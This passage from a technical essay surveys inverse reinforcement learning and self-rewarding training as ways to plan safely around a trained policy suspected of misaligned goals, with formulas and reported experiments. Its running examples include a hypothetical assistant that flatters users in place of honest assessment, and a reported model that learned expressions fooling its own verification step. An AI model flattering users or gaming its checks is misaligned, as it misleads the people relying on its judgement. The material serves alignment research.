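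Their simulation shows how wide the remaining doubt can be. An imaginary person, Alice, valued the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner didn't know these values and had to use six demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how much more Alice would like a driver who always steered right than one who always steered left. The true answer was 0.39. Rewards that fitted the feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner couldn't tell which driver Alice preferred. The method reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64 without knowing it.

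### Why the rewards need a limit

In the original environment, the suspect policy has zero regret even with no limit on the size of rewards. In the new coin level, without such a limit, walking right, walking left and choosing at random all have infinite worst-case regret, so the planner has no reason to prefer one to another.

The usual limit of −1 to 1 makes the problem well defined, but a different limit can change the answer. Suppose the designers think a coin could be worth up to 3 and a position only up to 1. Then the planner should walk left three times out of four, which brings the worst-case regret to 0.75. A person has to decide whether a coin can matter three times as much as a position, because the policy's behaviour gives no evidence either way.

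In their later paper, Lazzati and Metelli criticise the worst-case method on these grounds and add that it can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The common alternative is to pick any reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. In the coin game, this leads to a regret of either 0 or 1 without any warning.

### Any behaviour fits some reward

Considering only two rewards made the example look simpler than it is. An outcome in this game has two parts, where the character ends up and whether it has the coin. In training, the character could end up only at the right end with the coin or at the left end without it. In the new level, the other two combinations are possible, the right end without the coin and the left end with it.

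If a reward can assign any value from 0 to 1 to each of the four combinations, the training record implies only that the first is worth at least as much as the second, and it doesn't constrain the other two. The worst-case regret in the new level is still 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 if the policy had always walked left in training. Repainting the walls and leaving the coin in place would give 0.5 too, since a reward could depend on wall colour. A warning based on this regret would go off at every change, so it would not be much use.

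Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that any behaviour, like that of the twitching creature, maximises some utility function if the function can depend on complete histories of the world. So we can't predict anything about what a system will do next from knowing only that it maximises *some* utility function.

The natural reply is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Suppose it depends only on where the character ends up. In one level the character could reach a hill or a lake and went to the hill. In another it could reach the lake or a mine and went to the lake. Then the hill is worth at least as much as the lake, and the lake at least as much as the mine. This gives a definite prediction about a third level, which nobody has observed, where the character can reach the hill or the mine. Going to the hill there has zero regret under every remaining reward.

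The prediction can also fail. If the character goes to the mine, the only final-state rewards that still fit are those that value all three places equally, and an observer would have good reason to doubt that the system has a goal of this kind. If rewards can depend on whole histories, behavior in the first two levels rules nothing out in the third. So I don't think Shah's point defeats the idea of extracting a reward, but it does mean that the prediction depends heavily on restricting rewards to final states.

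In the coin game, the result depends entirely on which features the rewards are allowed to depend on. If they can depend only on the character's final position, the planner should walk right, and if they can depend only on the coin, it should walk left, with zero regret in either case. Both restrictions are simple and fit the training record. The useful warning, a regret of 0.5, appears only if somebody anticipated that the goal might concern position or the coin, and left out the colour of the walls.

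A sensible restriction can still leave the important part of a reward undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of methods can't guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward once the dynamics change.

For example, suppose a lever delivers a red ball or a blue ball with equal chance. Pulling it is worth 0.5 on average if the reward is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and also if the reward is 0.5 for either colour, so no behaviour with this lever can distinguish the two rewards. If someone alters the lever so that it always delivers blue, pulling it is worth 0 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second.

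For a language model, a changed situation usually means a new kind of prompt. The log-probability formula can't provide a warning here, because it gives a reward for a new prompt only after the researcher runs the policy on that prompt, and the policy is optimal for the resulting reward. To get a warning, the researcher has to use the old prompts to compute a reward based on features that also apply to the new ones, such as accuracy or tone.

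### Goals that diverge later and goals that were wrong already

If the intended reward $r^*$ is among the rewards that the planner considers, the minimax-regret rule comes with a guarantee. The planner's true regret can't exceed the worst case it computed:

$$J^{*}_{\text{new}}(r^*) - J^{\pi_W}_{\text{new}}(r^*) \;\le\; \max_{r \in F \cap B} \left[ J^{*}_{\text{new}}(r) - J^{\pi_W}_{\text{new}}(r) \right].$$

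But $r^*$ is in the feasible set only if the policy was optimal for $r^*$ in training. Whether pessimism helps depends almost entirely on this condition.

The coin game meets this condition. The designers wanted the policy to get the coin, and it did so in every training level, whatever its reason for walking right. "Get the coin" is therefore one of the candidates, and the planner protects it without having to identify it as the intended one. The policy that collected too many keys had a similar fault, since hoarding keys did no harm while keys were scarce.

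In a variant of the game, every training level has a gem at the left end and a coin at the right. The designers still want coins, but the trained policy always walks left. "Get the coin" is not in the feasible set, because the policy fails under that reward in every training level. The set does include "go left" and "get the gem". In a new level with a longer corridor and the same layout, walking left is optimal under both, so the planner computes a worst-case regret of 0, although its regret under the intended reward is 1.

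If the gem and the coin swap places, these two candidates disagree and the planner does raise an alarm. A person who responds might then notice that the designers want neither gems nor the left end. That would be luck, though, because the planner is only uncertain about which of those two goals the system has.

The flattering assistant from the earlier example has this second kind of fault, because people wanted honest assessments but training had already produced flattery. When users start showing it contracts instead of essays, a pessimistic planner might have to choose between pleasing the user and praising the prose, but honesty won't be among its options.

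No trained policy is perfect, so one could loosen the condition and admit every reward under which the policy's regret in training is at most some limit $t$, as Lazzati and Metelli do. If the policy missed the coin in 5% of training levels, setting $t$ to 0.05 admits the intended reward again. In the gem game, however, $t$ would have to be 1 to admit it. With rewards between 0 and 1, that admits every possible reward, and the planner's uncertainty would be as great in the training levels as anywhere else. Someone also has to choose $t$ by judging how badly the policy behaved in training, and anyone who knew that $t$ had to be 1 would already know that the policy had the wrong goal.

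### Watching the policy in a second environment

If one environment leaves several rewards standing, a second might eliminate some of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this can go for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$. Their first theorem lists every reward that fits a single policy. It has the same form as the earlier formula for feasible rewards, with $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ in place of the shortfall term:

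$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is the average value of the state that follows action $a$. The values $V$ can be any function of the state, and each choice gives a different reward with the same optimal policy. In a grid with 100 cells and five actions, a reward is 500 numbers. The policy determines only 400 of them and leaves the other 100 free, because the probabilities in each cell must sum to one.

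The freedom exists because the policy shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. Suppose an agent with $\lambda = 1$ chooses between a green door and a plain one, and the plain door never gives any reward. Under one reward function, opening the green door gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Under another, opening it gives nothing immediately, but the room behind it gives 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.5, the green door is worth exactly 1 in both cases, and the agent chooses it 73% of the time.

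If the agent is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, it still chooses the green door 73% of the time under the first reward. Under the second, the room is now worth 9, so the agent chooses the green door more than 99.9% of the time. Observing the agent's choices at this discount factor therefore distinguishes the two rewards, which no amount of data at the first discount factor could do.

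The second theorem in Cao and colleagues generalizes this. It covers two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two settings differ enough in how actions affect the future, either the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both. If none fits, the assumption of one stable goal, pursued optimally in both settings, was wrong.

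The theorem's assumptions are hard for a trained network to meet. Nobody can change the discount factor of a finished network, and training it again with a different one might produce a system with another goal, while the theorem requires the goal to stay the same. Changing the environment is easier, but the policy must also be optimal in the new one, and a network that repeats its old behavior isn't. Cao and colleagues also point out that estimation errors can spoil the result if the equations connecting the two policies are close to degenerate.

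*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a learner can choose any environments, the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

Testers can also search directly for environments that expose problems. The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) picks the environment where the current reward estimate is predicted to do worst. In the coin game, that would mean moving the coin but not the walls.

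*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a learner that chooses from a fixed set of dynamics. Within that set, the worst-case loss from planning on the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories. Outside it, some error can remain because no dynamics in the set test certain aspects of the reward. This matters for a system suspected of having misaligned goals, because testers may be unable to stage the most important situation, and opposite goals can sometimes fit everything a system does.

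A more basic problem with using these results to support pessimism is that a test that exposes a misaligned goal can also remove the worst-case regret that would have warned of it. Suppose testers put the coin at the left end and the policy walks right, ignoring it. "Get the coin" no longer fits the policy's recorded behavior, so it drops out of the feasible set, while "Reach the right end" stays in. If those were the only two candidates, the planner now walks right with a worst-case regret of 0.

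The designers learn something from the test because they know the game is about coins, so they can compare what the system pursues with what they wanted. A planner with information only about the system's behaviour can't make that comparison, and the better it identifies the system's goal, the more confidently it pursues that goal.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even someone who knew a system's goal might not be able to predict its behaviour in a new setting, because that behaviour also depends on what the system expects its actions to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this source of uncertainty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, that it maximises a known utility according to that model, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in training.

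Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a competent system chooses treatment 1. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observable in training. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. We can't tell from the training record which model the system has, so we can't tell which treatment it would choose.

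The record narrows the possible advantage of treatment 1 for the new patients, in the system's estimation, to between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The theorems give the exact requirement for an observer to rule out a decision. This requirement is easier to meet when the new condition was already common in training, and observations from further experiments can narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the range returns to −1 to 1 and the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the system did before.

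The real advantage of treatment 1 lies in the same range, because the real world also has to fit the data. To minimise worst-case regret, a planner given the right goal would therefore give treatment 1 to two-thirds of patients, chosen at random. Its worst-case regret would be 0.27. This caution is useful, but it comes from uncertainty about what the treatments do. If the planner were also uncertain about the goal, the range would be wider.

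Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has come to pursue its own measure of health instead of the biomarker that doctors record. Without an assumption about how the two measures are related, an observer can infer nothing about the system's choices in the new setting. If the system's measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the biomarker does, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.64 and 0.82. That range is only a little wider than before, but the observer needs another way to know that the 90% figure is right, because the system's choices in training can't establish it.

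## What happens when models are trained on rewards derived from themselves

In the experiments closest to this closed loop, researchers train language models on scores computed from the models' own outputs, with no human labels or answer key. The score usually measures the model's confidence, or whether a response agrees with the model's most common answer, whereas the disputed proposal compares the model with a reference policy. Also unlike the proposal, researchers usually recompute the score as the model changes, and they optimise the score itself, not a lower bound on it. The score still comes entirely from the model, so the experiments show what happens to a model's errors when nothing outside it can correct them. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, so the researchers can check the answers afterwards.

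### How the loop makes a model more certain

The simplest score is the log probability that the model assigns to its own response, and it is a kind of extracted reward. Lazzati and Metelli's average reward takes this form under one of their assumptions. The log-ratio formula does too, up to a constant, if the reference policy makes all responses equally likely.

Planning on the log-ratio with the original reference gave back the same policy. Training on the log-probability doesn't, because each round penalises departures only from the current model. If $\pi_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds, the best next policy is

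$$\pi_{k+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_k(y|x)\,e^{\log \pi_k(y|x)/\beta} = \pi_k(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The assistant that flattered 79% of the time would flatter 94% of the time after one round and 99.6% after two.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally uses problems with known answers and rewards correct responses. Unsupervised RLVR does without the known answers. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times, and every response that reaches the most common final answer earns a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect. If the majority answer has probability $p$, one complete update raises it to

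$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds, whether or not it is right.

He and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 as long as the same answer stays in the majority and each update makes some progress. On four mathematics problems, the majority answer's probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The proof covers only majority voting. They give a less rigorous sketch for scores based on confidence, but one of those scores, self-certainty, doesn't meet the sketch's main condition.

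### Accuracy rises and then falls

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and about 17,000 mathematics problems. He and colleagues tested the model on problems from three competitions. Early in training, majority voting did as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The five scores they compared failed in different ways:

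| Score | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reaching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability | Repetitive text |

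Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses per problem and KL penalty mostly postponed the decline, and nearly every setting degraded in the end. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. A KL penalty is already a kind of pessimism, but under majority voting it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Its weight was only 0.005, so a heavier penalty might have kept the model closer to its starting point, though presumably with smaller early gains.

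Unlike most of these scores, an extracted reward stays fixed during planning. One test came closer to that by setting the rewards only once. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, set the rewards from the majority votes, and made 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy in all three competitions dropped to zero. The set-up was deliberately extreme, but it shows that freezing the reward doesn't by itself prevent collapse.

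To see what happens to individual errors, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the highest-confidence response was usually correct.

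Results depended heavily on the starting model in a comparison of 11 Qwen and Llama models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed by step 40. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained further on worked reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout. In both families, the larger model of a matched pair collapsed sooner.

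### Where the loop helps

In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Stability on small sets makes the method useful for adapting a model to one particular set of questions. He and colleagues tried this with two mathematics models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition. They compared the trained models' average accuracy on single answers with the accuracy of a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original models.

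| Model | Original model, majority vote | Trained model, single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Accuracy rose above the majority-vote figure. If training had only made the models certain of their original majority answers, accuracy would have stopped at that figure, so training on some problems must have changed the models' answers to others.

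Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, the researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident response was mostly wrong, and each time it went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. In the other, they chose 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. Training on those still improved the competition scores.

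So a self-derived reward can sometimes improve a model, despite the objection. But the loop didn't correct the errors it was rewarding. After 100 steps, every majority answer in the set of 32 was wrong, and the model was growing more certain of them. He and colleagues attribute the gains elsewhere to extra confidence, which helps on a new problem if the model's confidence there already correlates with correctness. They also cite an earlier suggestion that the first gains come from learning the expected answer format, which would help even when the answers used in training are wrong.

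### Why more problems can make things worse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses the parameters that all problems share to explain why adding training problems can cause collapse. A bias that pushes every answer the same way, such as a tendency towards one particular number, gets a training signal from every problem. The parameters specific to one problem get only $1/N$ of the signal when there are $N$ problems. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared bias has longer to grow.

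Ding's mathematical model gives each problem two possible answers. A shared bias grows while the likelier answer has a probability below about 79%, and shrinks once most problems are more certain than that. The number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^{\star}/F(a)\right]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. $F(a) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$ is the speed at which a problem sharpens by itself when its more likely answer has log-odds $a$ and probability $p$. The highest speed, $F^{\star}$, is about 0.096 and occurs when $p$ is about 79%.

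Suppose each problem's likelier answer starts at a probability of 62%, so that $a = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $F(a)$ is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. The numerator is about 2.6 in simulations, so the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. Above the threshold, the simulated reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The similarity to He and colleagues' range of 128 to 512 problems means little, because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely and doubling it would cut the threshold to less than a quarter.

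Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the network trained only on majority votes, and collapse became more common as the number of problems grew. A version designed to cancel any shared bias never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added such a bias back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, but Ding didn't test it in a pretrained language model.

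One attempted fix, a bonus for using both answers equally often, stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned a balanced pattern of confident answers that had nothing to do with the sums.

### Is a good reward already in the model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, are much more optimistic. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, and that nobody needs to train a separate one. Next-token training looks for the probabilities that make the training text most likely. One method of inverse reinforcement learning solves the same mathematical problem, so the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens can also serve as estimates of future reward. Adding up the resulting rewards over a whole response $y$ to prompt $x$ gives

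$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y|x) + V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, $\alpha$ is the weight on a bonus for randomness, and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Apart from that baseline, this "endogenous reward" is the log-probability again.

Li and colleagues report that the endogenous reward beats language models prompted to act as judges and can surpass reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward improves the bound on the model's error. With imitation alone, the bound grows with the square of the response's length, because early mistakes lead to later ones. After reinforcement learning, it grows only in proportion to length.

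The analysis assumes that the training text came from an expert who was nearly optimal for the true reward. Under that assumption, a response common in the text is probably good. Without it, a popular belief that reheating makes old rice safe could easily score higher than a rarer correction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward cannot be identified even with a perfect expert, so they analyse only comparisons between responses.

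A pretrained model's probabilities contain outside information, since people wrote most of the text it was trained on. But if later training has taught a policy to flatter, extracting a reward from it means treating a flattering policy as the expert.

He and colleagues found that training on trajectory-level entropy, which is this log-probability divided by the length of the response, led to repetitive text. That is also a reason for caution, but they recomputed the score as the model changed, while the endogenous reward comes from the original model.

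### What the guarantees for self-rewarding training cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a model that repeatedly generates pairs of responses, scores them by its own log-probability, and trains on the difference. Their guarantee limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own most likely response. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

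$$\Pr_x\left[p_T(x) \le 1-\delta\right] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Here $p_T(x)$ is the probability that the final model gives to its most likely response to prompt $x$, so the left side is the share of prompts for which that probability is at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any most likely response has in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely responses.

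Because $q$ is below 1, the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as training continues, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. But the bound does not measure correctness, so an assistant that always flatters has $\kappa_0 = 1$, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

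Extra rounds also have little effect on the bound. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, so with the constants fixed, even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound.

The exact update also preserves the ranking of responses, as the squaring example showed. Training can make an unsure starting model more confident, but if that model ranks a wrong response first, the response stays first unless sampling or fitting errors displace it.

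Li and colleagues therefore need a starting model that learned from a good expert, while Fu and colleagues need one with a clear first choice and a model class that can represent the ideal update. Their more detailed guarantees cover a simple class of linear models, and they leave Transformers to future work.

### Telling good loops from bad ones

The loop helps when confidence already tends to go with correctness, and it reinforces errors when it doesn't. The reward doesn't show which is happening. In He and colleagues' experiments, the majority-vote reward rose in the successful run on 32 problems, in the run where the majority answers were almost entirely wrong, and in the runs that collapsed. Some failures are obvious without an answer key, because the text repeats itself or every problem gets the same answer, but those signs are absent when a model has become certain of a plausible wrong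 answer.

He et al. propose a quick test of a starting model that counts the training steps until fewer than 1% of its majority-vote rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. They describe the test as needing no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one the correct answer would give.

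Ding tried to predict collapse in the small Transformer from measurements of the initial network, without labels. The predictions ranked the risk fairly well, but they matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, no more often than predicting collapse every time would have. For one network, the measured risk was zero, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

A model can sometimes usefully check its own answers if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this with Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The model wrote an expression and then checked it step by step. Training on these verdicts worked much better than training on the model's confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, as the model found expressions that fooled the check, but their accuracy then recovered. The base model succeeded with only one of two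 checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

The model can follow a fixed procedure for arithmetic, but the flattering assistant has none for judging whether its praise was deserved. Even if it approves its own assessment, someone still has to read the draft to find out whether the assessment was honest.

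## A reference policy as the point of comparison

Designers usually still have the model from before the training that worries them. This earlier model can serve as an external reference because it wasn't derived from the suspect policy's behaviour, and it is easy to consult. Designers can use it to set the zero point of a reward, without which a lower bound on that reward is meaningless. They can also use it to limit the suspect policy's behaviour directly, without using a reward.

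### Why a lower bound needs a baseline

Most evidence about the intended reward consists of comparisons between two responses. In the standard model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same amount $b(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ cancels in the subtraction, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. The extraction formula also determines the reward only up to such an amount, because its constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ is unknown.

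The gap is harmless when a planner ranks responses to one prompt by a single reward, but it can make a worst case over several rewards arbitrary. Suppose comparisons of the flattering assistant's responses are consistent with two rewards. Under reward A, honesty beats flattery by 1. Under reward B, flattery beats honesty by 0.2. Computing a worst case requires a specific value for each response under each reward. Say A gives honesty 1 and flattery 0, while B gives them 5 and 5.2. Then A is always the worse case, and the planner chooses constant honesty. Now add 10 to both of A's values. This doesn't change the result of any comparison, but B is now always the worse case, and the planner chooses constant flattery. If the offset can be anything, every policy has a worst case of minus infinity.

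The remedy is to measure each policy against a baseline $\pi_b$ under the same reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in U}\left[J^{\pi}(r) - J^{\pi_b}(r)\right].$$

The offset appears in both terms and cancels. If the baseline is honest half the time, a policy that is honest with probability $p$ improves on it by $p - 0.5$ under A and by $-0.2(p - 0.5)$ under B. Any other value of $p$ than one half does worse than the baseline under one of the two rewards, so the planner keeps the baseline. If more comparisons ruled out B, the planner would switch to always being honest.

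Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) build this subtraction into a complete method in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first find the reward that makes the recorded human preferences most likely, then keep every reward that fits the preferences nearly as well. They choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline among these rewards. They recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the recorded pairs as the baseline.

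Their guarantee holds because the planner could always choose the baseline, which scores exactly zero under every reward. Whatever it chooses must therefore score at least zero under every reward in the set. If the set contains the true reward, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, even when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. Good coverage matters only for improving on the baseline. The shortfall against any other target policy shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided that the comparisons contain enough information about how the target differs from the baseline.

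Applying pessimism one response at a time, as the disputed proposal does, can lose this floor. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses two versions of a penalty measured from a reference. The first computes one penalty for the whole policy, based on how its average response differs from the reference's in directions that the data covers poorly. This penalty is zero for the reference, so the result can't be worse than the reference on the paper's objective, which includes the KL penalty. The second subtracts a separate margin from each response's reward. It can be used directly in standard training, but its bound no longer falls to zero when the target is the reference.

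### From an imaginary opponent to an imitation loss

The search over all plausible rewards in Zhan and colleagues' method is computationally hard in general. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that engineers can run, and it uses a policy's implied reward to get there. They start from

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_b)\right] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + L(r) \right\},$$

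where $y$ comes from the policy and $y_b$ from the baseline. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ explains the human comparisons. An imaginary opponent picks the reward that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, but pays for contradicting people's choices. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the opponent gains from making the policy look bad.

Under some conditions on the set of rewards, which linear reward models satisfy, the maximum and minimum can swap places. The policy then responds to a fixed reward, and its best response is the familiar tilted reference policy $\pi_r$. That policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, so the opponent's problem becomes

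$$\min_r \left\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_b)\right] + L(r)\right\}.$$

The next step replaces the reward with its expression in terms of the policy, $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z_r$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and the part with $\pi_0$ doesn't depend on what the opponent chooses. What is left is a loss for training a policy directly:

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y_b|x)\right] + L\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right).$$

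The first term is the loss for training a model to imitate examples, here the baseline's responses, so the opponent now amounts to a penalty for making those responses unlikely. The second term is ordinary direct preference optimisation.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a single comparison in which a person preferred $a$ to $b$. Direct preference optimisation pushes the probability of $b$ to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability between $a$ and $c$. A policy that gives half its probability to $c$, the worst response, therefore fits the comparison perfectly. Adding the imitation term, with the preferred response as the baseline, moves all the probability to $a$.

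Writing the reward in terms of a policy isn't circular in this loss, because the policy is the unknown and the comparisons inside $L$ determine it. Without $L$, only the imitation term remains, and the policy that minimises it is the baseline. If the baseline were the suspect policy, the method would then return the suspect policy, just as planning on the extracted reward did. The algebra is nearly identical in the two cases, and the only difference is whether the calculation uses judgements from outside the policy.

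The measured gains are modest. On 150 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the imitation term beat its starting model 79.0% of the time, against 77.3% without the term. The version with the term beat the version without it 56% of the time, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the term raised the model's win rate against a GPT-4 model from 17.3% to 21.0%. In a second series of models, the two versions performed almost equally.

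### When the source of the data is unknown

Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires a baseline that the comparison data covers well, and some rival methods assume that the reference policy generated the responses. In practice, the responses often come from several other models, including commercial ones whose probabilities outsiders can't see. Barla and colleagues designed their ensemble of policies for this situation, and it uses the lowest of several extracted rewards.

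The offset problem comes up again there, because each policy in the ensemble implies rewards with its own unknown constant. Taking the lowest without a correction could mix up a low opinion of a response with a low constant. So for each policy and prompt, the method subtracts the average log-ratio over responses to the same prompt in the data that the policy didn't train on. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest corrected probability in the ensemble:

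$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y|x) \propto \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y|x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is the correction for policy $\ell$. A response needs support from every policy to remain likely.

On AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, the researchers measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point:

| Starting model | Ensemble | χ²PO | Preference loss plus imitation |
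|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χ²PO is a preference method with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy. The last column is the approach of Liu and colleagues, but the comparison may understate it. Barla and colleagues trained it to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, whereas Liu and colleagues used only the preferred ones. Also, GPT-4 supplied the preference scores in the training data, so these results rest on another model's judgement, not directly on people's.

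The proof covers only problems with finitely many prompts and responses. The large experiments used a faster version that combines the policies one token at a time and omits the offset correction. The exact version draws a response from one policy and keeps it only if the rest of the ensemble gives it enough support. After longer training, the policies agreed so rarely that the test took about 80 hours, compared with about an hour and a quarter for the fast version. Barla and colleagues suggest having the model reply "I do not know" when no response survives, but they didn't test this. It would be a version of the original proposal's fallback, with uncertainty from preference data.

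### Limiting behaviour without a reward

A reference can also restrain a suspect policy directly. Suppose that no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so $\pi(y) \le C\,\pi_0(y)$ for every $y$. Let $h(y)$ be the harm that a response does, with zero for a harmless one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; C\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y) = C\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

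Expected harm is at most $C$ times that of the reference policy. If there is reason to think the reference does little harm on average, we don't need to extract a reward or even know which responses are harmful.

The flattering assistant's reference policy flattered 40% of the time, so $C = 1.2$ caps flattery at 48%, down from 79% in the trained policy. Among the policies within the cap, the one closest to the trained policy in KL divergence flatters 48% of the time and is honest 49.5% of the time, up from 20%. Pessimism about the extracted reward, by contrast, had made the assistant slightly more flattering.

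The cap also limits improvements. If training had raised the share of the time the assistant is honest from 50% to 79%, the same cap would reduce it to 60%.

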